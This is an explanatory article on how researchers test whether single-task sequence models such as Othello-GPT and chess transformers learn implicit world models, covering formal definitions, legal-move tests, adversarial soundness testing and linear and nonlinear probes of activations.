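# Do models trained for one task learn the structure of their domain? How implicit world models are tested

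## What does it mean for a single-task model to have a world model?

In machine learning, an implicit world model is a representation of a domain's states, and of how one state changes to the next, that a model learns without being trained on them directly. The idea comes up whenever a neural network learns one narrow task from records of what happened. For example, a network trained on millions of Othello games, each written only as a list of moves, can name a legal next move in a game it has not seen. The lists do not include the board or the rules. The network may have formed an internal representation of the board, or it may reach the answer some other way, and it may not be possible to tell which from its moves alone. Researchers have devised several tests for this, mostly on small artificial worlds, but the results do not always agree, partly because "implicit world model" has more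 than one definition.

### Networks that predict the next token

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. In the standard description, given in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026), the input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters, adds further parameters, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs come close to the desired ones on a set of examples, the training data. Researchers then measure the network on test data, which were not used in training, because a network can score well on the training data by memorising them. Freeborn notes that networks with millions of parameters can fit even random labels perfectly, yet networks of the same design generalise well when the data have structure.

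Most of the networks at issue process sequences of tokens, symbols from a fixed list: pieces of words in a language model, moves in a game, turns in a taxi ride. In next-token prediction the network receives the beginning of a sequence and outputs a probability for every token that might follow. As Zhu (2026) sets out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, these single steps together fix a probability for every complete sequence:

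p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) · p(x₁ | x₀) · … · p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training raises the probability of the token that in fact came next, over and over, across the whole training set.

Most experiments on implicit world models use the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at every position in the sequence, using a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier positions. A mask blocks information from later positions, so the prediction cannot depend on the tokens being predicted. After the last layer, a linear step converts the vector at the latest position into a score for each possible next token. The intermediate numbers are called activations. For L layers and T tokens, they form a grid of L × T vectors, which anyone who has the network can read or overwrite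 while it runs.

### One task, and two questions about it

A single-task model is trained on one prediction or decision task in one domain, then evaluated without further training. A general chatbot is not a single-task model, because its training text touches on nearly everything people write about.

Two questions about such a model are easily confused. The first is whether the model, with its parameters frozen, has learned its domain, which researchers can test by feeding it sequences and examining its outputs or internal activity. The second is whether what it has learned helps when it is trained further on a few examples of a new task in the same domain. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes the difference formal. To study adaptation, it treats the trained network as a learning algorithm, which takes in a small dataset and returns a new function,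 and examines which functions the network tends to return. Success on one question does not guarantee success on the other, because further training changes the parameters. It may leave unused a representation that the frozen model had, or build one that the frozen model lacked.

The phrase "world model" also has an older, more literal use. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to act for reward, engineers often train a network directly to predict what the world will do next, then let a planner try out actions inside it. Zhu calls such a network a dynamics model. It takes the history so far and an action and outputs a probability distribution over the next observation, whereas a policy outputs the action. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, calls these simulators explicit world models. He uses "implicit" for predictive structure in a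 network's learned representations, with no separate simulator to run, and notes that the literature uses the term inconsistently. For example, *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) reserves "explicit" for simulators that people program by hand, which makes every learned dynamics model implicit, including those Oh would call explicit.

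Oh's usage is the one that suits single-task models, because of what they are trained to predict. Finding the state represented in a network is surprising if the network was trained to predict only the next move, but not if it was trained to predict the next state.

### A walker on a line

A state is everything about the present situation that determines what can happen next. A transition is the change from one state to the next after a move or a step of time. A world with finitely many states and a fixed rule that gives the next state for each state and token is a finite automaton. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the textbook definition: a set Q of states, an alphabet Σ of tokens, a transition function δ that maps a state and a token to a state, a start state q₀, and a set of accepting states. They add a reject state with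 no way out. Every illegal token leads to it, and all other states are accepting. A sequence is legal if it never reaches the reject state.

A finite set of states can still be very large. For example, a taxi ride through Manhattan fits this form if each state is a pair of the current intersection and the destination. The street map that Vafa and colleagues use has 4,580 intersections, so there are about 21 million such pairs.

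The parts of an automaton are easier to see in a much smaller example, a walker on a short line that Vafa and colleagues simulate in their 2025 paper. In the largest version, the line has five positions. The walker starts at position 1. The token R moves it one position to the right, L moves it one to the left, and "stay" leaves it in place. L is illegal at position 1 and R is illegal at position 5, because the line ends there. So δ(3, R) = 4, while δ(1, L) is the reject state. The sequence R, R, stay, L, R, R, R takes the walker from position 1 to positions 2, 3, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

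| Token | Position after it | Legal next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | stay, R |
| R | 2 | L, stay, R |
| R | 3 | L, stay, R |
| stay | 3 | L, stay, R |
| L | 2 | L, stay, R |
| R | 3 | L, stay, R |
| R | 4 | L, stay, R |
| R | 5 | L, stay |

For training, Vafa and colleagues generated 100-token walks totaling 10 million tokens, choosing each token with equal probability from the legal ones. A perfect predictor would therefore give "stay" and R a probability of 1/2 each at position 1, "stay" and L 1/2 each at position 5, and all three tokens 1/3 each at positions 2, 3 and 4. The inputs and targets don't include the positions, and positions 2, 3 and 4 share the same target.

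A network could make these predictions by keeping track of the position. It could not plausibly rely on memorizing full-length walks, since there are more than 10⁴³ legal walks of 100 tokens and the training set holds about 100,000. But it could learn move patterns that determine the position in some cases. For example, four R's in a row always end at position 5, and four L's in a row always end at position 1. A network could learn a number of such patterns, treat every other case as the middle of the line, and be right at most steps without representing the position.

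### A definition that looks inside the network

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a world model by a correspondence between the world W, the data X from observing it, the activations Z the network computes from the data, and a simplified picture of the world, M. For the walker, W is the walk as it happens, X is the written sequence of tokens, Z is the activations at some layer, and M is the position, from 1 to 5.

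Two routes lead from W to M. The direct one is to look at the line and note the position; call this function φ. The other goes through the network. Observation turns the walk into tokens (α), the first layers turn the tokens into activations (f₁), and a readout turns the activations into a position (g). The activations contain the world model if both routes arrive at the same answer,

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

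for every state w of the world. Trained networks are seldom exact, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation. They add that a merely approximate match points to a world model that explains only part of what the network does, perhaps alongside assorted rules of thumb.

Both φ and g have to be simple. Otherwise, g could recover the tokens from the activations and count the walker's steps itself, so a network could meet the definition without having counted them. Researchers must decide in advance which functions count as simple. For g, they usually choose linear functions and look for one by training a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from the activations.

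Finding a readable world model in a network doesn't show that the network learned it, because it may have been in the data all along. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function obtains M directly from the input. They cite a theorem by Takens, which shows that for systems that evolve by a smooth rule, under mild conditions, a window of 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity already contains a distorted copy of the full n-dimensional state, so finding that copy inside a network is not evidence of learning.

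The walker fails the same condition. Its position is always 1 plus the number of R's minus the number of L's, which is a linear function of the token sequence, so reading the position from a network's activations with a linear probe does not yet show that the network learned it. But it is tricky to compare "simple" functions on spaces of very different size, and Li and colleagues suggest replacing the trained layers with random ones as a control, to see whether a readout of the same kind still works. If it does not, the original readout probably depends on something the trained layers compute.

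A world model may also follow trivially from the task. If the network's task were to print the walker's position, its activations would almost have to contain that position. Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" if no simple function recovers it from the output. The walker's position meets this condition because the ideal output is the same at positions 2, 3 and 4.

The picture may also be present in the activations but have no effect on the output, because the later layers use something else. A world model is "causal" if M determines at least one varying aspect of the output, and "causally complete" if it determines all of it. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. Experimenters fixed the neuron's value during generation, a kind of edit called an intervention.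 The network produced negative text when the value was zero and positive text when it was one. The neuron was causal for the review's tone but not causally complete, since tone alone does not determine the next character.

A world model may also hold for only part of the world, which Li and colleagues call a local world model. Their example is a language model that other researchers tuned on descriptions of a small, closed domain. Its activations tracked the state of that domain, but nothing indicated that the same representation mattered for other text. A network that followed the walker correctly for the first twenty steps and then lost it would also have a local world model. Li and colleagues suspect that a local world model is the most researchers can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

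This definition is weaker in one respect than the ordinary idea of a world model, because it covers states and leaves the effects of actions to future work. A network could satisfy every condition above without containing the rule that R leads from 3 to 4.

### A definition by behaviour alone

Under the definition in the 2024 paper by Vafa and colleagues, which does not refer to activations, a model has recovered the world if, after every legal sequence, it gives positive probability to exactly the continuations that the rules allow. After R, R the walker stands at position 3, so the model must allow the continuation R, R and exclude R, R, R. After R, R, R it must allow R and exclude R, R. Trained networks give every token some probability, so in practice the test needs a threshold, which Vafa and colleagues mostly set at 0.01.

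They also prove that a model meets this definition if and only if, at every step, the next tokens it treats as legal are exactly the legal ones. This holds because a sequence is legal exactly when each of its tokens is legal at the point where it appears. The equivalence covers only perfect models. A model that is almost always right about the next token can still be far from recovering the world, so researchers dispute how useful legality scores are.

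A model can meet the behavioural definition without meeting the internal one, and vice versa. Li and colleagues point out that one could easily write a program that stores every possible sequence of tic-tac-toe moves in a table and looks up the resulting board. The program would meet the behavioural definition because it would never make a mistake, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Conversely, a network may accurately record the walker's position, and use that record, but occasionally output an illegal token because something else in the computation interferes. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) make the general point in *World Modeling in Transformers* that behaviour underdetermines the mechanisms that produce it. They would rather give up the yes-or-no question of whether a network has a world model and study "world modeling", the various processes by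 which a network represents its environment, keeps track of where it is, and uses both.

Both approaches have advantages. The behavioural definition works for any model whose output probabilities are available, and it doesn't require deciding which readouts are simple. It also concerns what a user of the model would notice. Li and colleagues look inside the model because they think the dispute is often about whether good performance could last beyond the test conditions, and accuracy under those conditions can't distinguish a lookup table from a world model. In the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues are less hopeful about that method because the internals of large models are hard to understand, and even a correct account of them may not reflect how the model behaves on new data. An implicit world model is a representation, so the internal definition fits the term better. But a claim to have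 found one is weak if the model's behaviour contradicts it and nobody can explain why.

### Why the worlds are small, and why Othello

Testing a model against either definition requires knowing the real state, to check a readout, or the full set of legal continuations, to check the output. For most real data neither is available. Li and colleagues observe that even for a network that recognises handwritten digits, the world includes people with pens and paper, and a precise mathematical model of it is probably impossible. In a game or on a known street map, however, a short program can compute the state after every move. Researchers can then check each answer exactly, generate as many sequences as they want, and withhold chosen ones from training. Freeborn argues on similar grounds for starting with well-defined targets and leaving language, the harder case, until the framework is secure.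 As a result, most of the evidence comes from worlds with finitely many states and no element of chance. Vafa and colleagues name the restriction to finite automata as the main limitation of their 2024 work.

Othello has become a standard choice because it is simpler than chess but still far too large to memorise. Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap at least one opposing disc. Opposing discs are trapped when they form an unbroken straight line, horizontal, vertical or diagonal, between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. All the trapped discs then flip to that colour. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither side can move, and the side with more discs wins.

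Black has four legal openings: C5, D6, E3 and F4. Suppose Black plays C5. The white disc on D5 is now between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White can answer only at C4, C6 or E6. Discs never leave their squares, but a disc may change colour many times, and a single flip can make a square on the far side of the board legal or illegal.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on transcripts of such games and named it Othello-GPT. It has 8 layers, 8 attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side) in each layer, and vectors of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four centre squares. For example, A4 is token 4 and H6 is token 58. A game is a sequence of at most 60 tokens, with no token for a pass.

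They trained one version of the network on each of two collections of games. The championship games came from two online archives of 7,605 and 132,921 games, and they used 80 per cent of these, about 112,000, for training. Expert players made these moves to win. The synthetic collection is more than a hundred times as large, with 20 million games for training and 3,796,010 for validation. Its moves are legal but otherwise random, so it reflects the rules of the game without any strategy.

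Neither version receives the board, the colour of a disc, the name of the player to move, the rule about flipping, or the result of a game. The vectors for the 60 tokens start out random, so nothing in the input indicates how the squares are arranged, such as that C4 lies directly below B4. Both versions are trained to predict the next move in the transcript, whether or not it is a good one.

Outside the centre, a square is occupied exactly when its token has already occurred. Occupancy is therefore a linear function of the input, and by the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, representing it does not count as learning. Colour, however, depends on which discs each move flipped, and in what order. For that reason, Li, Hopkins and their co-authors trained their probes to distinguish black, white and empty squares, and did not count the easier distinction between empty and occupied.

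## Does predicting legal moves show that a model knows the rules?

The oldest test of an implicit world model uses only the model's output. Researchers give the model the beginning of a game and check whether the move it predicts as most probable is legal. They repeat this for many positions and report the share of legal predictions. The rationale is that legal moves depend on the position, so a model with no information about the position should often predict illegal moves.

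How often a model that doesn't know the rules would break them depends on the domain. On the walker's line, "stay" is legal at every position, so a model that always predicts "stay" scores 100 per cent without keeping track of anything. A high score is informative only in domains where it is hard to find a legal move without knowing the state.

### Asking a chess model where a piece stands

Predicting legal moves in chess is hard because a move's legality depends on whose turn it is, where the pieces are, how each piece moves, and whether the move would leave the player's own king in check. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on up to 200,000 games, written in a notation that gives each move's starting square and destination but doesn't name the piece. For example, "f1b5" means that the piece on f1 goes to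 b5. Each square is one token, so the model predicts the starting square first and then the destination.

Researchers can therefore use the model's own vocabulary to test whether it tracks the board. Toshniwal and colleagues give the example of a game that begins e2e4, e7e5, g1f3, b8c6, d2d4, h7h6. They then add the token f1, so the model's next prediction is where the piece on f1 will move. That piece is a white bishop, which can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the model predicts g1, it may not be representing the piece as a bishop, since bishops never move sideways. If it predicts g2, it may not be tracking the white pawn on that square.

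The test used 1,000 positions, each 51 to 100 moves into a game that the model had not seen. When the added token was the starting square of the move actually played, the model trained on 200,000 games predicted a legal destination 97.7 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for the model trained on 50,000 games and 74.0 per cent for the one trained on 15,000. When the token was instead the square of a different piece that could legally move, even the best of these models dropped to 91.9 per cent.

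Predicting a piece's destination still depends on both where the pieces are and where a good player would put them. To test location alone, Toshniwal and colleagues trained more models on games in which some moves carried an extra letter for the piece, such as N for a knight. At test time they left the letters out of the game and added one at the end. After the six moves above and the letter N, the model should predict f3 or b1, where White's knights stand. A model trained on 200,000 games with letters on 15 per cent of the moves named a correct square in all 1,000 positions when they asked about the type of piece that moved next, and in 99.6 per cent when they asked about another type.

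This is good evidence that the model could work out where pieces stood from a long list of moves. However, the letters also give information about the board, so these models did not learn from moves alone. With only 15,000 games, the letters helped a lot, raising the share of legal destinations from 74.0 to 88.4 per cent. With 200,000 games, the model did about as well without them (97.7 per cent) as with them (97.0 per cent), so it could probably get the same information from the moves.

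With 200,000 training games, most of the remaining mistakes involved blocked paths or checks. With 15,000 games and no letters, the model moved a piece in a way that kind of piece cannot move in 168 of the 1,000 positions, ignored a blocking piece in 48, and left its own king in check in 40. With 200,000 games, the counts were 1, 10 and 12. The model apparently learns how each piece moves easily, given enough games, but takes longer to learn about blocked paths and checks, which depend on several pieces at once. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that it may partly imitate the clear paths and safe kings in its training games, without having learned a general way to compute them.

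### Othello-GPT and the missing opening

Li and colleagues applied the same test to Othello-GPT at every step of games held back from training. The top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the network trained on 20 million random games, and 5.17 per cent of the time for the one trained on championship games. Before training, the network's top prediction was illegal 93.29 per cent of the time, so arbitrary guesses are rarely legal in Othello.

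These error rates are per move, so the chance of at least one error grows over a game. If errors were independent, a network with a 5.17 per cent error rate would make at least one illegal prediction in about 96 per cent of 60-move games, compared with 0.6 per cent of games at the lower rate. The random collection was also more than a hundred times as large as the expert one, so we can't tell from these two networks whether random games are better training data than expert games.

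A network could score well by memorising games. To test this, Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on a different set of 20 million random games, which excluded every game that opens with C5. C5 is one of four possible first moves, so this removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. The network's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent on sequences it had never seen.

The control rules out memorisation of complete move sequences, but little else. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some positions from the missing games may still have occurred in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the network sees only moves, never boards, so it could not have memorised the positions themselves. A bigger gap is that the control does not rule out reliance on shorter move patterns, like the ones that reveal the walker's position in some cases. The network could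 have learned such patterns from games that open with D6 and applied them to games that open with C5.

### Perfect prediction and nearly perfect prediction

Next-move legality is worth taking seriously because Vafa and colleagues proved that a model recovers the automaton if and only if, after every legal sequence, the next tokens it allows are exactly the legal ones. They call this condition exact next-token prediction.

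The usual test checks only one token per position, while the theorem is about the full set of legal tokens. The walker model that always predicts "stay" passes the test but does not satisfy the theorem's condition, because it excludes R and L. The chess models had a milder form of the same problem. Toshniwal and colleagues also checked as many of a model's most probable squares as there were legal destinations, for example the top five squares in a position with five legal destinations. For the model whose top prediction was legal 97.7 per cent of the time, only 85.6 per cent of these squares were legal.

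The theorem also applies only to models that never make mistakes. Vafa and colleagues use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to show that a nearly perfect predictor can be far from recovering the automaton. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with 7 columns of height n. They may choose any column that isn't full, and they play until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. Only the number of discs in each column affects which moves are legal, so the state is a list of seven numbers, each between 0 and n.

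Now take a model that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever has happened in the game. It contains no information about the board. But its predictions are exactly right in every state in which no column is full, because all seven moves are then legal. There are (n + 1)⁷ possible lists of seven numbers, and n⁷ of them have no column at n, so the share of such states is

n⁷ / (n + 1)⁷ = (n / (n + 1))⁷.

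For n = 1000 this is about 99.3 per cent. The model would score even higher on the top-prediction test, about 99.9 per cent, if it broke the tie by always choosing the first column. Its move would then be illegal only when that column is full, which is the case in one state out of 1,001.

Cumulative Connect-4 shows that a legality rate means little until we know how well a model could do without the state. It is not evidence that Othello-GPT ignores the board, because the example depends on very tall columns. At the height of an ordinary Connect-4 grid, n = 6, only about 34 per cent of states have no full column. Legal moves are also much harder to guess in Othello, as the untrained network's 93 per cent error rate suggests, so a score of 99.99 per cent there is more impressive than 99.9 per cent in cumulative Connect-4.

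It also shows how a mistake about the state can stay hidden. Two boards with fewer than k discs in every column allow the same moves for at least the next n − k turns. A model that confused them would make no illegal move until long afterwards, and a shorter test would miss the mistake. To catch such mistakes, Vafa and colleagues compare whole continuations. By that standard, their taxi models did poorly on compression, although nearly 100 per cent of their predicted turns were legal.

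### Playing against the model

Another option is to keep checking single moves but search for games in which the model fails, much as researchers have done with strong Go programs. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) does this for chess. It tests whether a model is sound, meaning that the model chooses a legal move after every legal sequence that can still continue. Soundness is a weaker requirement than recovery, because a sound model may leave out some legal moves. The paper cites a 1967 result by Gold that no learner can in general recover even the language of a finite automaton exactly from sample sequences alone, but later work suggests that soundness is achievable under reasonable assumptions. Testing for soundness also requires no probability threshold, because it concerns only the move the model would play.

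One counterexample is enough to disprove soundness. To find one, an adversary program plays White against the model, using only legal moves. The attack succeeds if the model replies with an illegal move or declares an unfinished game over. Balogh and Jelasity compare five ways of choosing White's moves:

- The illegal-move oracle looks one reply ahead. For each legal move, it checks how much probability the model would give to its most likely illegal reply, and it plays the move for which this is highest.
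- The board-state oracle uses a probe that reads the board from the model's activations. It plays the move after which the probe's reading is furthest from the real board.
- The detour player, which comes from the 2024 work by Vafa and colleagues, makes the legal move that the model finds least probable.
- The random player picks any legal move.
- The friendly player makes the legal move that the model finds most probable, so the model in effect plays itself, with White's errors corrected.

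Each adversary played 1,000 games against each model, starting from ten-move openings taken from the model's training data.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training objectives. Three of the sets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others contain 500,000 high-quality games from the database that Toshniwal and colleagues used, 8 million games the chess engine Stockfish played against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

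The first objective is ordinary next-token prediction. The second replaces the move played with a distribution over all legal moves as the training target. The model must give equal probability to every square that holds a movable piece and then, given the starting square, to every legal destination. This trains the model directly towards exact next-token prediction. The other two objectives are the same as these two, but with an added output that must predict the contents of all 64 squares. Only the first objective leaves the model to infer both the rules and the board state from games.

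On unseen games without an adversary, the models trained on the two smallest sets made legal moves 94.65 to 96.71 per cent of the time, and those trained on the three largest sets did so 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time. None of the 24 models was sound. The illegal-move oracle was the strongest adversary throughout. It succeeded in at least 97.2 per cent of games against every model trained on random play, but in only about 39 per cent against the next-token model trained on Lichess games. The last column of the table gives results for a variant of this oracle that maximises the total probability of all illegal replies.

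| Training games | Objective | Legal moves in unseen games | Random player succeeds | Oracle variant succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | next token | 96.3% | 95.4% | 100.0% |
| 10 million random | next token | 99.9% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 10 million random | distribution | 99.9% | 87.4% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality | next token | 96.4% | 82.3% | 100.0% |
| 8 million Stockfish | next token | 99.8% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
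| 8 million Stockfish | distribution | 99.9% | 91.3% | 98.5% |
| 16 million Lichess | next token | 99.9% | 10.7% | 48.1% |
| 16 million Lichess | distribution | 99.98% | 91.4% | 95.1% |

The difference between the average case and the worst case is large. On unseen random games, the next-token model trained on 10 million such games makes an illegal move about once in 700 moves. Against the original oracle, its games lasted an average of 51.5 moves after the opening, counting both sides, so it usually failed within about 26 replies. The oracle also succeeded in other setups. Its success rate against the Lichess model rose to 65.4 per cent when the model sampled from its four most probable tokens instead of always taking the top one. Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 models using another transformer design, LLaMA, and the oracle succeeded in at least 64.6 per cent of games against each of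 them.

But these success rates partly reflect false endings, not only how badly the models understand the rules of movement. Against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, the oracle forced an illegal move in 44.5 per cent of games and a false ending in 50.2 per cent. Early endings are often consistent with the data from human games, since about 70 per cent of the Lichess games stop before the rules require it, mostly because somebody resigns.

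Many of the models, especially those trained on large sets with the distribution objective, also break down abruptly once a game passes 150 moves, the maximum length in the training sets. Balogh and Jelasity see this as a sign that the models don't use an abstract representation of the board, which would not depend on the length of the game. That conclusion may be too strong, because the GPT-2 design they used learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and the vectors for positions beyond the limit are never trained. A model that tracked the board perfectly up to move 150 could still fail at move 151 for that reason. The LLaMA models encode position differently, and some of them kept making legal moves past the limit, though most of their errors came before it.

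### Illegal moves and bad moves

Ordinary next-token training on expert games may not be the best way to get a chess model that follows the rules, although the table suggests it is. Strong players almost never give away a queen for nothing, which is legal, and never move a rook diagonally, which is illegal. A model trained only on their games gets almost no examples of either, so training pushes the probability of both towards zero. In random games, by contrast, a terrible legal move is as likely to appear as a good one, and only illegal moves are always absent.

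Toshniwal and colleagues had already encountered this problem when they asked the model where pieces other than the one actually moved could go. In one position, Black is in check, and the queen's only legal move is to c7, where White can attack it. The model predicted c6, which is illegal. Players would hardly ever choose the legal queen move, so the training games offer little guidance on what the rules permit.

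A model trained on good games can therefore appear to know the rules as long as play stays close to good games. To check this, Balogh and Jelasity gave the Lichess next-token model openings of random legal moves instead of openings from its training data. The illegal-move oracle's success rate rose from about 39 per cent to 66.7 per cent after 20 random moves, 78.5 per cent after 40, and 86.4 per cent after 60. With the longest openings, even the random player's success rate rose from 10.7 to 49.5 per cent. The rules are the same in these positions, so much of the model's apparent reliability depended on playing from familiar positions.

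The expert-trained models may also have done so well because they won quickly, which left them fewer chances to make an illegal move. Against the random player, the Lichess next-token model's games lasted only about 50 moves after the opening, although it broke a rule in just one game in ten. Most of the others must have ended properly, presumably because a model that imitates decent players soon checkmates an opponent who moves at random. The distribution objective, used on the same training games, does not train a model to prefer good moves. The resulting model's games against the random player lasted about 132 moves, close to the length limit, and it eventually failed in 91.4 per cent of them. Its success rate in the table is far worse than the next-token model's, but it may well be better at distinguishing legal moves from illegal ones.

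Models trained on random games allow a fairer comparison of the objectives because they don't learn to win. With 10 million random games, the distribution objective increased the average length of a game against the illegal-move oracle from 51.5 to 81.4 moves. More data also helped, as the average with next-token training was 20.9 moves for 500,000 random games and 27.9 for 2 million. But the distribution objective didn't always improve results. On the 500,000 high-quality games, it shortened games against the random player from 65.4 to 49.4 moves, and the success rate rose from 82.3 to 99.4 per cent.

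Requiring the model to state the board made little difference. With next-token training, the oracle variant's success rate went from 48.1 to 41.7 per cent for the Lichess games, from 64.4 to 66.1 per cent for the Stockfish games, and from 99.4 to 99.5 per cent for the 10 million random games. Yet in all three cases, the added output correctly identified the contents of more than 99.9 per cent of squares in unseen games. These models contained the information needed to choose a legal move, but it is doubtful that their move predictions relied on it.

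## Can the state of the world be read from a model's activations?

Some of Balogh and Jelasity's chess models could output the whole board because they were trained to. Othello-GPT has no such output, so if it tracks the discs, the record is in its activations. Nobody chose the form of that record, so researchers have to look for it with probes. The first probes gave a puzzling result, which turned out to depend on how the researchers had labelled the squares.

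### Building a probe

To build a probe, researchers freeze the trained network's parameters, run it on many games, and save its activations. For Othello-GPT, each saved vector h contains the 512 numbers at the latest move, after one particular layer. A short program replays the same moves and records what is on each of the 64 squares. The probe learns to predict these recorded states from the activations, and the network itself never receives them.

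A linear probe for one square has three vectors of 512 weights, one for each label. It multiplies each weight vector by h, entry by entry, adds up the products, and converts the three sums into probabilities. For the label "black" this gives

P(black | h) = exp(w_black · h) / (exp(w_black · h) + exp(w_white · h) + exp(w_empty · h)).

Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the correct label more probable. Each weight vector is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe picks the label whose weight vector has the largest dot product with h. With 64 squares and three labels, a full set of probes has 192 directions.

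A nonlinear probe does a little more computation than a linear probe, which can only add properties up. Li and colleagues' version multiplies h by one matrix, sets negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix. This lets it respond to combinations of properties.

The last step is to measure the probe's accuracy on activations held back from its training. Li and colleagues held back a random fifth of their pairs. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg tested their probes on 1,000 separate games. This is a stricter test because a random split of pairs can put neighbouring positions from the same game in both the training and test sets. Researchers usually repeat the procedure for every layer to find where in the network a property becomes readable.

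### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53 per cent of the time. Their linear probes did much better, but the error rate never fell below 20.4 per cent at any layer. They also trained probes on a copy of the network with random parameters, where the lowest error rate was 26.7 per cent. Training the network had therefore reduced the lowest error rate by a surprisingly small 6.3 percentage points.

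By contrast, the nonlinear probes' error rate for the network trained on random games fell from 11.3 per cent after the first layer to 1.7 per cent after the seventh. On the untrained copy, it never fell below 25.4 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda and colleagues probed the same network with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, so the label of an unchanged disc switches with every move. With these labels, a linear probe was 90.9 per cent accurate at the earliest layer they tested and 99.6 per cent at the seventh of the eight layers. Their nonlinear probe for black and white peaked slightly lower, at 98.7 per cent. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer in each case.

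| Study | Probe | Labels | Network | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | linear | black, white, empty | untrained | 73.3% |
| Li and colleagues | linear | black, white, empty | championship games | 76.4% |
| Li and colleagues | linear | black, white, empty | random games | 79.6% |
| Li and colleagues | nonlinear | black, white, empty | untrained | 74.6% |
| Li and colleagues | nonlinear | black, white, empty | championship games | 90.6% |
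| Li and colleagues | nonlinear | black, white, empty | random games | 98.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | linear | mine, yours, empty | random games | 99.6% |

The labels matter so much because a disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and which player that is. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m and p have the same sign and white when they differ.

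Suppose the network stores m and p along two separate directions. A linear probe for colour then has to find a weighted sum, a·m + b·p + c, that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two ways for a disc to be black require

a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0,

and adding these gives c > 0. The two ways for it to be white require

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0,

and adding these gives c < 0. No such sum exists, so the linear probe fails even though the activations contain everything needed to work out the colour. A small nonlinear probe can combine the two signs without difficulty.

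This also explains the linear probes' mediocre scores. A little under half of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be about 73 per cent accurate. Li and colleagues' linear probes did only slightly better, and Nanda and colleagues got at most 75.0 per cent when they repeated the test with black and white labels.

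Ownership is also more natural for the network to represent than colour. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs are the mover's. A network that represents ownership can therefore use the same computation on every turn, but if it represented colour it would need a separate computation for each player, or an extra step to convert colour to ownership.

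Nanda and colleagues' probe of an untrained network was only 34 to 37 per cent accurate. This is worse than always answering "empty", so the probe had probably not learned even the easy part of the task. Li and colleagues' probe of an untrained network is a more useful baseline because it is harder to beat, at about 73 per cent. Nanda and colleagues also report a baseline that gives each square its most common label at that point in the game, which was 61.8 per cent accurate. The new probe is far more accurate than all of these.

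### From 64 squares to a board

Accurate probes don't show that the network represents the squares as parts of one board. The network could use unrelated directions for B4 and C4 and represent which squares are neighbours in some other way, or not at all. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) examines this by projecting Nanda and colleagues' probe directions onto two dimensions. In the projection, neighbouring squares are next to each other, and the rows and columns form roughly straight lines.

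Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, measured this structure more carefully. Instead of 192 independent directions, their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three labels. It also learns a linear map that turns the activations h into a matrix B. The score for a label c on a square s is

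score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c.

All squares must therefore share the same three label vectors, and all labels the same 64 square vectors. When each square vector has 52 numbers and each label vector has two, this probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes, and is still 99 per cent accurate. Compressing the linear probes to about the same number of parameters with an ordinary method lowered their accuracy to 85 per cent, so the directions evidently share a more specific structure than redundancy alone.

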